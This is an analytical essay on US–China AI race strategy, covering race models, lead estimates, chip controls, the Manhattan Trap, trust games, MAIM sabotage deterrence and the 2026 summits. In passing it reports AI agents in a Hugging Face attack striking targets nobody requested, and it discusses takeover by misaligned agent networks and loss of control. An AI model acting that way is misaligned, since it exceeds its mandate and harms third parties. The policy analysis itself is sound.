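In this version of the model, a longer lead makes the winner safer, as the planners claim, but enmity matters just as much. Cutting enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 improves safety as much as doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4. A coalition that doubled its lead by methods that also doubled its rival's enmity would be no safer than before.

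The number of teams and how much they know also affect the risk. The table gives the probability of disaster, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* with μ set to 1. At that value, a team gains as much from dropping all its precautions as from the largest possible advantage in capability.

| What teams know about capabilities | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
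|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about their own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in every row of the table. The table does not cover an exception, which occurs when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

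More surprisingly, the risk in the model is lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Once capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival knows exactly how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. This counts against the hope that openness will calm a race, but the model only covers openness about capabilities. It does not cover what would happen if teams could check each other's precautions.

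Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge and building trust between nations. The first recommendation supports Aschenbrenner. If four American labs merged and faced one Chinese project, there would be two teams instead of five, and the risk at full enmity with public capabilities would fall from 83 to 67 per cent. But the model assumes the same enmity between every pair of teams, and American labs probably fear China more than each other. If so, a merger would remove the milder rivalries and keep the worst one. Building trust between nations also fits poorly with a plan to isolate China.

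The model leaves out most of what a coalition would do to get ahead. Teams receive their capability by chance, and they cannot buy chips, deny them to a rival, steal weights, sabotage each other or sign agreements. The race happens once, so nobody learns from a small accident. Safety always slows a team down, although customers may well prefer a reliable AI system to a faster one. Armstrong and colleagues suggest some refinements themselves, such as different levels of enmity between teams and uncertainty about capabilities.

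The model also includes only one kind of disaster. A dictatorship that used AI successfully would count as a success for the dictator's team and, at most, as a loss for the others. The model therefore can't show whether keeping AI out of an autocrat's hands is worth a higher risk of losing control of it. Its percentages depend on invented units and shouldn't be read as forecasts, but the directions of the effects are useful.

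### How large the American lead is

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that did about as well as American models on mathematics benchmarks. In written answers to Congress, Anthropic (2025) estimated that R1 had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to 6. Amodei told ChinaTalk at the time that three to five American companies could make models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company had joined them.

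The estimates for 2026 are mostly shorter. In May, Anthropic said the lead was "at least several months". According to a Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the lead is about four months over Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July, the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Analysts quoted by Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks".

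Other measurements compare performance scores. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence figures in which the gap averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, then fell to 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3 per cent. China Daily is a state newspaper and has a reason to favour a small gap, but its figure continues the trend that Bloomberg Intelligence found.

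These percentages cannot be converted into a lead in months. As the best models approach full marks on a benchmark, the gap between them shrinks whether or not the weaker developer is catching up. Harder tests of particular skills can give very different results. In July, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which includes a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). For a strategy that relies on military superiority, this gap is more relevant than a general ranking.

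Comparisons of public models may also understate the lead. In April Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. The company says Chinese labs are beginning to keep their best models private too.

In *The Race to What?*, the debate coach Stefan Bauschard (2026) asks what the lead is supposed to be in, since one country could have the best model while another has AI in more of its factories, vehicles and hospitals. He thinks a lead matters only when it changes what one side can do to the other, for instance by enabling a cyberattack the victim cannot detect. Anthropic partly agrees. It treats model quality as the most important front in the competition, but accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster.

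The lead in publicly available models is probably a matter of months. If the coalition in the invented example had a four-month lead, it would finish its six-month repair two months behind, even without any theft.

### Chip controls and distillation

Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could extend their lead to between 12 and 24 months by 2028, mostly by tightening controls on chips. The United States introduced broad restrictions on exports to China in October 2022. China has since struggled to make enough advanced chips, partly because it cannot buy the most advanced chip-making machines. According to an analysis Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Another study it cites estimates that with stronger controls the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI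 sector. Executives at leading Chinese labs also say a chip shortage is holding them back, which is good evidence because they have little reason to help the American case.

Yet the lead in models has shrunk while the controls have been in force. Anthropic attributes this to smuggling, the use of data centres abroad, and distillation. There is evidence for the first two. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, found trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The Financial Times has reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia, which is possible because American law covers the sale of chips but not renting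 them remotely.

Anthropic's explanation is hard to test, however, because Anthropic can credit the controls if Chinese labs fall behind and blame loopholes if they keep up. Another reason for China's progress, according to Bloomberg Intelligence, is that its labs have learned to do more with fewer chips, possibly with some loss of performance. Anthropic, which would benefit commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, replies that finding such methods also takes a lot of computing power, so they cannot make up for the shortage. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* is more critical, and traces how a general concern about the misuse of AI narrowed into a campaign to slow one country. The controls have probably slowed China, since its own companies say so, but they have not produced a lead anywhere near 12 months in public models.

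Distillation lets a lab learn from a stronger model without stealing its weights. The lab collects the model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to imitate them. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

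Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), partly supports them, reporting that distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Anthropic wants Congress to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal. An unnamed US official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason for China's progress, but two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

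A lab cannot fully protect its lead by guarding its weights, because competitors can still distill the model by training on its outputs, which every customer can see. A secret national project could prevent this by not selling access, but outsiders would then find the project much harder to check. If Chinese labs rely heavily on distillation, an American slowdown would slow them too, because they would have less to copy. Officials who blame distillation for most of China's progress should therefore worry less about a slowdown than officials who think China has caught up on its own.

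### Tegmark's objection

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist whose group has worked on AI safety since 2017, thinks a lead of any length is useless if the winner cannot control what it builds. He distinguishes an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose as soon as either finishes. He considers the race to AGI a suicide race because he believes developers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He also expects the entente strategy to make China race harder, which would lead both sides to cut corners on safety.

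Tegmark thinks the repair would take far longer than the six months in the invented example. He says it would be worth waiting "another couple of decades" for AGI if necessary, which is longer than any plausible lead would last.

Tegmark proposes that countries concentrate on "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that help with specific goals, such as designing drugs or driving cars. Governments would set safety standards for AI as they do for medicines and aircraft. To sell an AGI, or even develop one that might be uncontrollable, a company would have to prove that the risk was below some limit, much as a jet engine maker has to show a failure rate below 0.0001 per cent an hour. He expects the United States and China each to adopt such standards out of self-interest and then press other countries to follow.

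This would work only if leaders in both countries came to share his view of the danger. Deciding what counts as tool AI would also be hard now, because companies already sell general-purpose agents for ordinary office work and do not fully control them.

A commenter, Noosphere89, replied that the real disagreement is over which danger is greater, losing control of AI or permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who thinks dictatorship is much more likely may accept a race that Tegmark would refuse. The commenter also suggested aligning an AGI by training it on large amounts of data showing human values before it became clever enough to deceive its trainers, and argued that researchers can try many such methods and only a few have to work. Tegmark answered that the plan contained no proofs or numerical limits on the risk, and that it would be "crazy" to launch AGI without them when regulators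 demand them for aeroplanes.

The fear of permanent dictatorship is in some tension with the fear of losing control, because a dictator who could not control an AGI could not use it to stay in power. Bauschard accuses Amodei of inconsistency for warning that AI could escape human control and then assuming that it will obey the Chinese state. But in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei covers both cases. He expects Chinese projects to risk losing control and adds that "even if they avoid those risks", they could dominate democracies militarily.

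Amodei responds to the main objection by saying that the risk is not fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he believes developers can build AI safely if they train, test and study it carefully enough, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who reproduced the AI workers' letter, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

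The 2026 attack on Hugging Face gives each side some evidence. OpenAI was one of the leading labs, yet its agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, so being ahead had not given it control. But the agents did little damage, and researchers could study what had gone wrong. Tegmark's objection defeats the plans if control takes decades to achieve, but a lead of a year or two could be enough if concentrated work can achieve control in that time. Nobody knows how long it will take, and so far the measured lead is well short of a year.

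### Amodei's turn to pacing

In January 2026 Amodei thought that slowing AI down was essentially impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. In September he asked the whole industry to slow down, a marked shift that Puel (2026) highlights in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for the change. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. He had also seen from the Hugging Face attack what a group of badly aligned agents might do, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He had not wanted a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to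 a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from them about the dangers of later ones. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
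2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked AI progress. Governments would have to help, since some of this coordination is legally difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and has since begun working with embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Evaluators could let labs verify each other's precautions, which is not possible in the race model, and a lab that can verify its rivals' precautions has less reason to abandon its own. But evaluators would also learn a good deal about each lab's capabilities, and in the model a race becomes more dangerous if competitors have that information. Evaluators would therefore need to report on safety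 without telling each lab how close the others were.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, but the second step needs more than goodwill among chief executives. The industry would first have to define a slower pace, perhaps by capability, computing power or the share of resources spent on new models. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, warn that if one major developer refused to join, the risk could remain almost as high as before. They also describe the science of verification as "nascent" and note that Trump had shown no interest in a slowdown. Some people think he could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating.

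In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, objects to those executives setting the pace of AI development. He agrees with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on everyone's speed could protect Anthropic's position, which is a reason for governments to write and enforce the rules. Amodei moves in that direction in his second essay.

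In *Part 2*, from November, Amodei proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He would let states pass stricter laws in most areas and keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness. He still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

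If the United States was four months ahead and China did not slow down at all, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days that halted all work would use up between half and three-quarters of the lead. The actual loss would be smaller because other work could continue during the wait. Even so, repeating the wait for two or three generations of models might use up the whole lead, unless the United States had also slowed China down.

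Amodei acknowledged this limit in September, when he argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He therefore wants to keep the chip controls while negotiating with Beijing, and according to Mowshowitz he supports three related bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. The controls give democracies time to be careful, but they also make Beijing less likely to cooperate on safety, because it sees them as an attempt to hold back its economy.

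### What remains of the entente strategy

Amodei has kept much of the 2024 strategy. He still wants democracies to stay ahead, relies on chip controls to keep them there, and puts coordination among democracies before any arrangement with autocracies. But he has dropped the instruction to scale up quickly. In 2024 he wanted the coalition to use its lead to gain military superiority and then persuade other countries to accept its terms. By September 2026 he wanted it to use its lead to slow down.

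His three steps do not mention military superiority or ask other governments to promote democracy, though he may not have given up on either. Four months earlier, Anthropic still called a lead a "fundamental prerequisite" for getting good terms from authoritarian states and said that safety talks with China would go best when the United States was far ahead. But a coalition that uses its lead to work on safety has less of it left to bargain with.

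The third step also changes China's role. In the entente strategy, the worst adversaries were brought in last, after isolation had left them no better choice. In the pacing plan, democracies need China's cooperation while it is still a capable competitor, because they can slow down for only a few months without that cooperation. The Toda Peace Institute gives another reason to involve rivals earlier, which is that a catastrophic loss of control would harm countries both inside and outside a coalition. It also expects a closed group of democracies to have trouble with verification, because the states the group most needs to check would be outside it.

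IFP suggests preparing for such cooperation before anyone agrees to it. It wants the United States to keep its lead and to use its talks with China to develop verification methods and guidelines for rapid AI progress. Little would be lost if the talks failed. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's first call for a slowdown as "fearmongering", but Leicht and Singer think Beijing may change its mind if Chinese companies begin to see the same dangers in their own models.

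## What rival states are expected to do

The 2024 plans require China and Russia to fall behind in AI, recognise that they have lost, and accept the winner's terms without starting a war. Amodei has since moved towards cooperation between competitors, but a national project or coalition on the 2024 model would still depend on a powerful state taking no drastic action when it sees defeat coming.

### What the plans assume

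In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner would wait to offer China a deal until the United States was clearly going to win, because Beijing would then know it had no better option. He says a losing state might make a last-ditch military attempt to sabotage the Western project, and he presents the offer partly as a way to avoid this. The timing would be delicate, because China might still think it could win if the offer came too early, and might already have attacked if it came too late.

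In his 2024 essay, Amodei expects the coalition's adversaries to take its bargain eventually, partly because they would not want to fight "a superior foe". He says little about what they might do while the coalition was still gaining that superiority. The USCC's recommendation does not address how China would respond to a publicly funded race against it.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that Aschenbrenner seems to assume the United States would reach superintelligence without China launching a preventive war. He also seems to assume that the United States would then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government at an acceptable cost. They think this "could be a tall order".

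Most of this writing concerns China, but Russia matters too. Russia is not in the race and could not win it, because it has no lab near the frontier, but it has a very large nuclear arsenal. If an American superintelligence could find Russia's submarines or intercept its missiles, Russia would lose its main protection.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence and argue that these same assumptions make the race a mistake. Their argument about war runs roughly as follows:

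1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, large enough to stop a nuclear power from retaliating.
2. States act rationally, care most about their own survival, and understand what superintelligence could do.
3. A state that expects a rival to get there first therefore expects to end up at that rival's mercy.
4. A project large enough to build superintelligence would be too large to hide.
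5. Once the rival has superintelligence, it is too late to resist, so a state that wants to stop the project must act before it succeeds.
6. A state that is losing the race therefore has reason to attack or sabotage the leader's project, even at some risk of a wider war.

Supporters of a race must accept the first two premises, because the first explains why coming second would be a disaster and the second explains why they expect China to race. The third and fifth follow fairly directly from those two. The fourth is Katzke and Futerman's main addition.

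China is not expected to choose all-out nuclear war, which would be as bad for it as losing. It might, however, gamble that a limited attack would stay limited, especially if it used cyber or conventional weapons. China's official policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, though its recent build-up has raised some doubts about this. Russian military planners have discussed limited nuclear strikes.

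Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons a leading state might not face such an attack. Its rivals might not have noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no race to win. The state might keep its project secret, which they think very unlikely. Or its rivals might believe they could still win, but this requires a close race, which leaves no spare time for safety.

If a rival's spies can steal the leading project's work, the rival keeps up and the lead disappears. But security tight enough to stop them leaves the rival with fewer ways to avoid defeat and more reason to use force. Tight security might also mean concentrating the work in a few places, which would make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

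The second of the paper's three dangers, after war, is that the winner loses control of what it has built. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but they argue that the first premise makes it both worse and more likely. A system that could defeat every army in the world could also defeat its owner. And superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it improved extremely fast, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. That speed would leave researchers very little time to develop new methods of control.

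The third danger is that whoever controls the system could use it against domestic opponents, so an American victory might end American democracy. To benefit from winning, a state would have to avoid all three dangers in turn.

### A game of trust

Someone could accept all of this and still think a race unavoidable. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how supporters of a race see the choice, as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if both had held back. If neither country races, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whether the other holds back (4 points instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0).

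Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of winning the race change the payoffs. If winning would probably bring war, loss of control or a coup, a state does much worse by racing alone than if both sides hold back. They call this game a trust dilemma. The table uses their numbers.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| **United States races** | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

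The United States does better by matching China's choice. Its payoff from racing is 1 rather than 0 if China races, and its payoff from holding back is 10 rather than 2 if China holds back. Mutual racing and mutual restraint are both Nash equilibria, but both countries prefer mutual restraint.

The payoffs also determine how much trust restraint would require. Suppose American officials think there is a probability *p* that China will hold back. On average, holding back is then worth 10*p* to them, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when 10*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, which means when *p* is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could work even if verification is far from perfect.

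But the result depends heavily on the 2 points assigned to winning alone. If winning were worth 9 points, American officials would need to be more than 50 per cent confident in China's restraint. If it were worth 10, they would need to be certain, and above 10 the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Aschenbrenner thinks an American victory would protect the free world from permanent dictatorship, so he would value it at much more than 2. The choice of game depends on how much one already thinks victory is worth, so it can't settle the argument.

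The table also gives both countries the same points. The danger to democracy would worry a one-party state much less, although Xi Jinping might fear that someone else in the party would control the system. If Chinese leaders value winning more than Americans do, they would need more trust before holding back.

Another example in the paper shows why a government might knowingly build a dangerous system. American officials on the verge of superintelligence think there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they go ahead, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they stop. If they consider both outcomes equally disastrous, they will go ahead. They would stop only if they thought the chance of China building it was below 10 per cent, so evidence about China's intentions could matter as much as progress in safety.

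### Could rivals see it coming, and would they attack?

Some parts of a superintelligence project would be hard to hide, because satellites can photograph data centres and analysts can follow purchases of chips and electricity. Rivals can use this evidence to estimate a country's computing power, but not what its models can do. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that existing tests of its abilities are imprecise and often misleading. Companies may also keep their best models private, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos.

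An intelligence explosion driven mainly by better software is the scenario that matters most and the hardest for a rival to detect, because the same data centres might use about the same amount of power before and after it. A rival could watch them for years and miss the few months in which the AI systems inside gained a decisive advantage. It would therefore have to either attack early, on weak evidence, or rely on spies inside the project.

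Rendall and colleagues also doubt that leaders would go to war over a rival's superintelligence programme. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and many officials would dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might fail to destroy the programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. The Soviet Union faced a similar choice in the 1940s and built its own bomb instead of attacking.

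They think the risk would rise if one country could clearly see that its rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war to prevent a smaller shift in the balance of power than an intelligence explosion would cause. Taiwan's chip factories add to the danger because China claims the island as its territory.

The first premise is also open to doubt. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countries could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, coming second would not be fatal, which would weaken the case for racing as much as the case for a preventive attack. But a government that wrongly believed its missiles were vulnerable might still be quicker to fire them in a crisis.

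Katzke and Futerman therefore have a good argument that a race creates some risk of war, but a weaker one that the risk is high. But even a small chance of nuclear war would be a very serious drawback, and the plans of 2024 barely account for it.

### Whether an agreement could be verified

In *The Manhattan Trap*, the threat of attack and the prospect of verification both depend on how much China can see of an American project. If China can see the project well enough to attack it, it can probably also check that the United States is keeping an agreement. Both become weaker if the decisive progress happens invisibly inside ordinary data centres. Anyone who defends racing by arguing that China would not notice in time is therefore also giving a reason why neither side could trust a treaty.

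Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman into why arms control is rare. Inspectors need to see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but anything else they learn could help their own state in a war. The problem is worst when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is used throughout the economy. AI in general has both traits, and Katzke and Futerman do not think a treaty could cover all of it.

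They are more hopeful about superintelligence. They think a project to build it would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can already see, and could be told apart from most civilian AI. Governments could add outside auditors, whistleblower protections and monitoring mechanisms in the chips. Governments could also separate the chips that train new models from those that run military systems, so that inspectors would learn fewer secrets.

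This looks harder now than it did in 2024. Companies train general-purpose models in the largest data centres and sell them for office work and programming. The next version of such a model might be an ordinary product or a step towards superintelligence, and an inspector could not easily tell which from outside. A merged government project on a secure site, like the one Aschenbrenner wants, would fit the paper's description better than today's commercial labs do.

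Katzke and Futerman acknowledge in a footnote that verification would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less hardware. Rendall and colleagues expect that, in the long run, better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. So an agreement might limit the largest training runs for some years, but it would need to change as the technology did. It could still be useful, because researchers could use those years to work on safety.

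### Does racing make the other side race?

Aschenbrenner treats competition with China as a given. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that US actions partly cause it. They accept that racing may make sense against an opponent certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and think cooperation or carefully designed deterrence could change the opponent's choice. In the trust game, announcing a Manhattan Project would make each side less confident that the other will hold back, and could leave both with too little confidence for holding back to make sense.

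They also make the case against racing depend less on any one disaster. Besides war, AI takeover and deliberate misuse, they list a series of smaller disruptions that together cause a collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that individually do what people ask. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives a reader little reason to reject the rest. Some could also arise long after a country had won the race.

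Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also take opposing arguments seriously, including that safety researchers need to study the most capable models, so slowing AI down would also slow safety work. This is close to Amodei's reason for rejecting a pause in 2023. The argument supports continued access to advanced models, but it does not require a country to get them first.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes four possible futures, including one called the US National Project. In it, the American government races to build advanced AI and then takes unilateral control of AI development around the world. China and Russia would have to lose the race and then obey American limits indefinitely, because any country that secretly restarted its own programme could reopen the race. Barnett and Scher consider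 the risk of catastrophe on this path unacceptable. They would rather have countries build the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI development together.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang start from the same fear of preventive attack but hope to use it to keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group, and Wang then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They object that advocates of an American Manhattan Project assume rivals would put up with a permanent imbalance of power, or a risk of extinction, when they could act to prevent it.

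Hendrycks and his co-authors propose an alternative called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War. A state that bid aggressively for sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so no state would try. The sabotage might begin covertly and escalate to open attack if that failed. They think the great powers are already more or less in this position, because AI projects are easy enough to disrupt. To make this standoff more stable, they suggest that governments make clear how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and allow some mutual inspection.

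MAIM relies on a threat to sabotage a project before it succeeds, so the state making the threat has to notice the danger in time, act quickly and do enough damage. Nuclear deterrence relies instead on a threat to retaliate after an attack, which works as long as enough of the nuclear power's weapons survive.

There is no agreed definition of a bid for superintelligence, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. Developers already use AI models to help build new ones, which some people would call the beginning of an intelligence explosion, yet no government has publicly treated this as grounds for an attack. A rival state might act too late if it waited for clearer evidence, or attack an ordinary commercial lab if it set a low threshold.

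Sabotage might also fail. A lab can keep copies of its weights in several places and move its work to other data centres. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough and cite several critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A physical attack would be more reliable, but it would mean bombing the territory of a nuclear power. If Washington doubted that Beijing would do that, the threat would not deter it.

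Supporters of MAIM can answer that delaying a project can be enough. The American lead in public models is only a few months, so an attack that set a lab back by that long could erase it. Knowing this, a leader might decide that a race was not worth provoking rivals. But the threat of sabotage could also encourage governments to hide and protect their projects better, which would leave rivals less sure that they could still stop those projects.

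MAIM is therefore much easier to defend as a warning about national projects than as a lasting system of peace. A Manhattan Project cannot produce the promised lead if the threat of sabotage works, and if the threat fails, governments will be racing again after spending years preparing to attack each other's data centres.

### What wargames suggest

No country has yet faced this choice, so some researchers have asked people to act it out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held over four years. Players act as governments and AI companies and make decisions as AI becomes more powerful, while facilitators determine the outcomes.

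The players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. According to Katzke and Futerman, states that were behind in the race regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leading states. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that without an earlier treaty guaranteeing other states' autonomy, a trailing state "will likely feel justified in launching such attacks".

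Under Aschenbrenner's plan, the leader would promise not to attack other states, but only after its victory was clear. In the game, players needed that guarantee earlier, while the leader could still be stopped and had a reason to bind itself.

These results are suggestive at most. They come from the facilitators' observations of play, without a controlled comparison between different rules. The game assumes that transformative AI will arrive and that it will matter enormously, both of which a sceptic would question. Players also risk nothing when they order an attack, whereas real leaders could lose cities and would probably be more cautious.

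### What China says and does

China's official plans put more emphasis on using AI widely than on building superintelligence, although the argument for a national project assumes that China is racing to build it. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for an "AI Plus" programme to spread AI through industry, science and public services. The guidelines set targets for adoption of AI agents and devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. In July 2025 China published a plan for global AI governance and proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI.

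Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, at least in public. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in avoiding regulation and know more about AI than the officials they lobby.

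Some evidence suggests that China is racing to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company's ultimate goal was superintelligence, and NBC News reported the following month that China was starting to talk about the subject. A secret programme might not appear in official documents, just as the Roosevelt administration did not announce the Manhattan Project. But leading Chinese companies publish the weights of very capable models, which would be surprising if China were secretly racing for supremacy.

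According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, the United States now lets China buy Nvidia's H200 chips under licence, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China has ordered few because it wants to build its own chip industry. If Bessent is right, Beijing cares more about independence from American suppliers than about having the most computing power as soon as possible. A government that expected the contest to be over in two years would probably buy every chip it could get.

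So the evidence better fits a China that wants to be strong in AI over the long term than one in an all-out race. But if Chinese leaders came to believe Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", they would have good reason to start racing.

### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. At the first meeting, in Beijing in May, they promised "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, welcomed the meeting for bringing AI into a more pragmatic dialogue and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. American analysts were more reserved. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, neither government's official account explicitly mentioned the contest over technology. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S.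 Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* describes new boards for managing trade that seemed to leave AI, advanced chips and export controls "outside the room".

The meeting also showed that China has bargaining power. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* notes that the United States had eased some controls on AI chips, while China had suspended its own export controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November. American manufacturers need these materials. Amodei's 2024 plan to isolate the worst adversaries would be hard to carry out against a country that can cut off supplies in return.

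In September Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). He kept chip controls out of the talks. Xi then visited Washington, where the two governments agreed to set up the alert channel and to hold regular discussions of AI's risks and benefits. The summit produced no major breakthroughs but could help stop problems from escalating, according to Wu (2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

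The White House's name for these discussions, the Super Intelligence Dialogue, is misleading. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the term AI and uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general. The Chinese version of the same statement calls the discussions the AI Dialogue. The dialogue does not commit either government to limits on superintelligence in the usual sense.

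In public, Xi sounded keener on AI safeguards than Trump did. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi called for them at the White House while Trump resisted new curbs. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to use the dialogue well and to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Beijing has its own reasons to say this, because limits on the leading country suit the one in second place, and talk of human control commits China to little without inspections.

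According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said before the third meeting that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips. The new rules also covered overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

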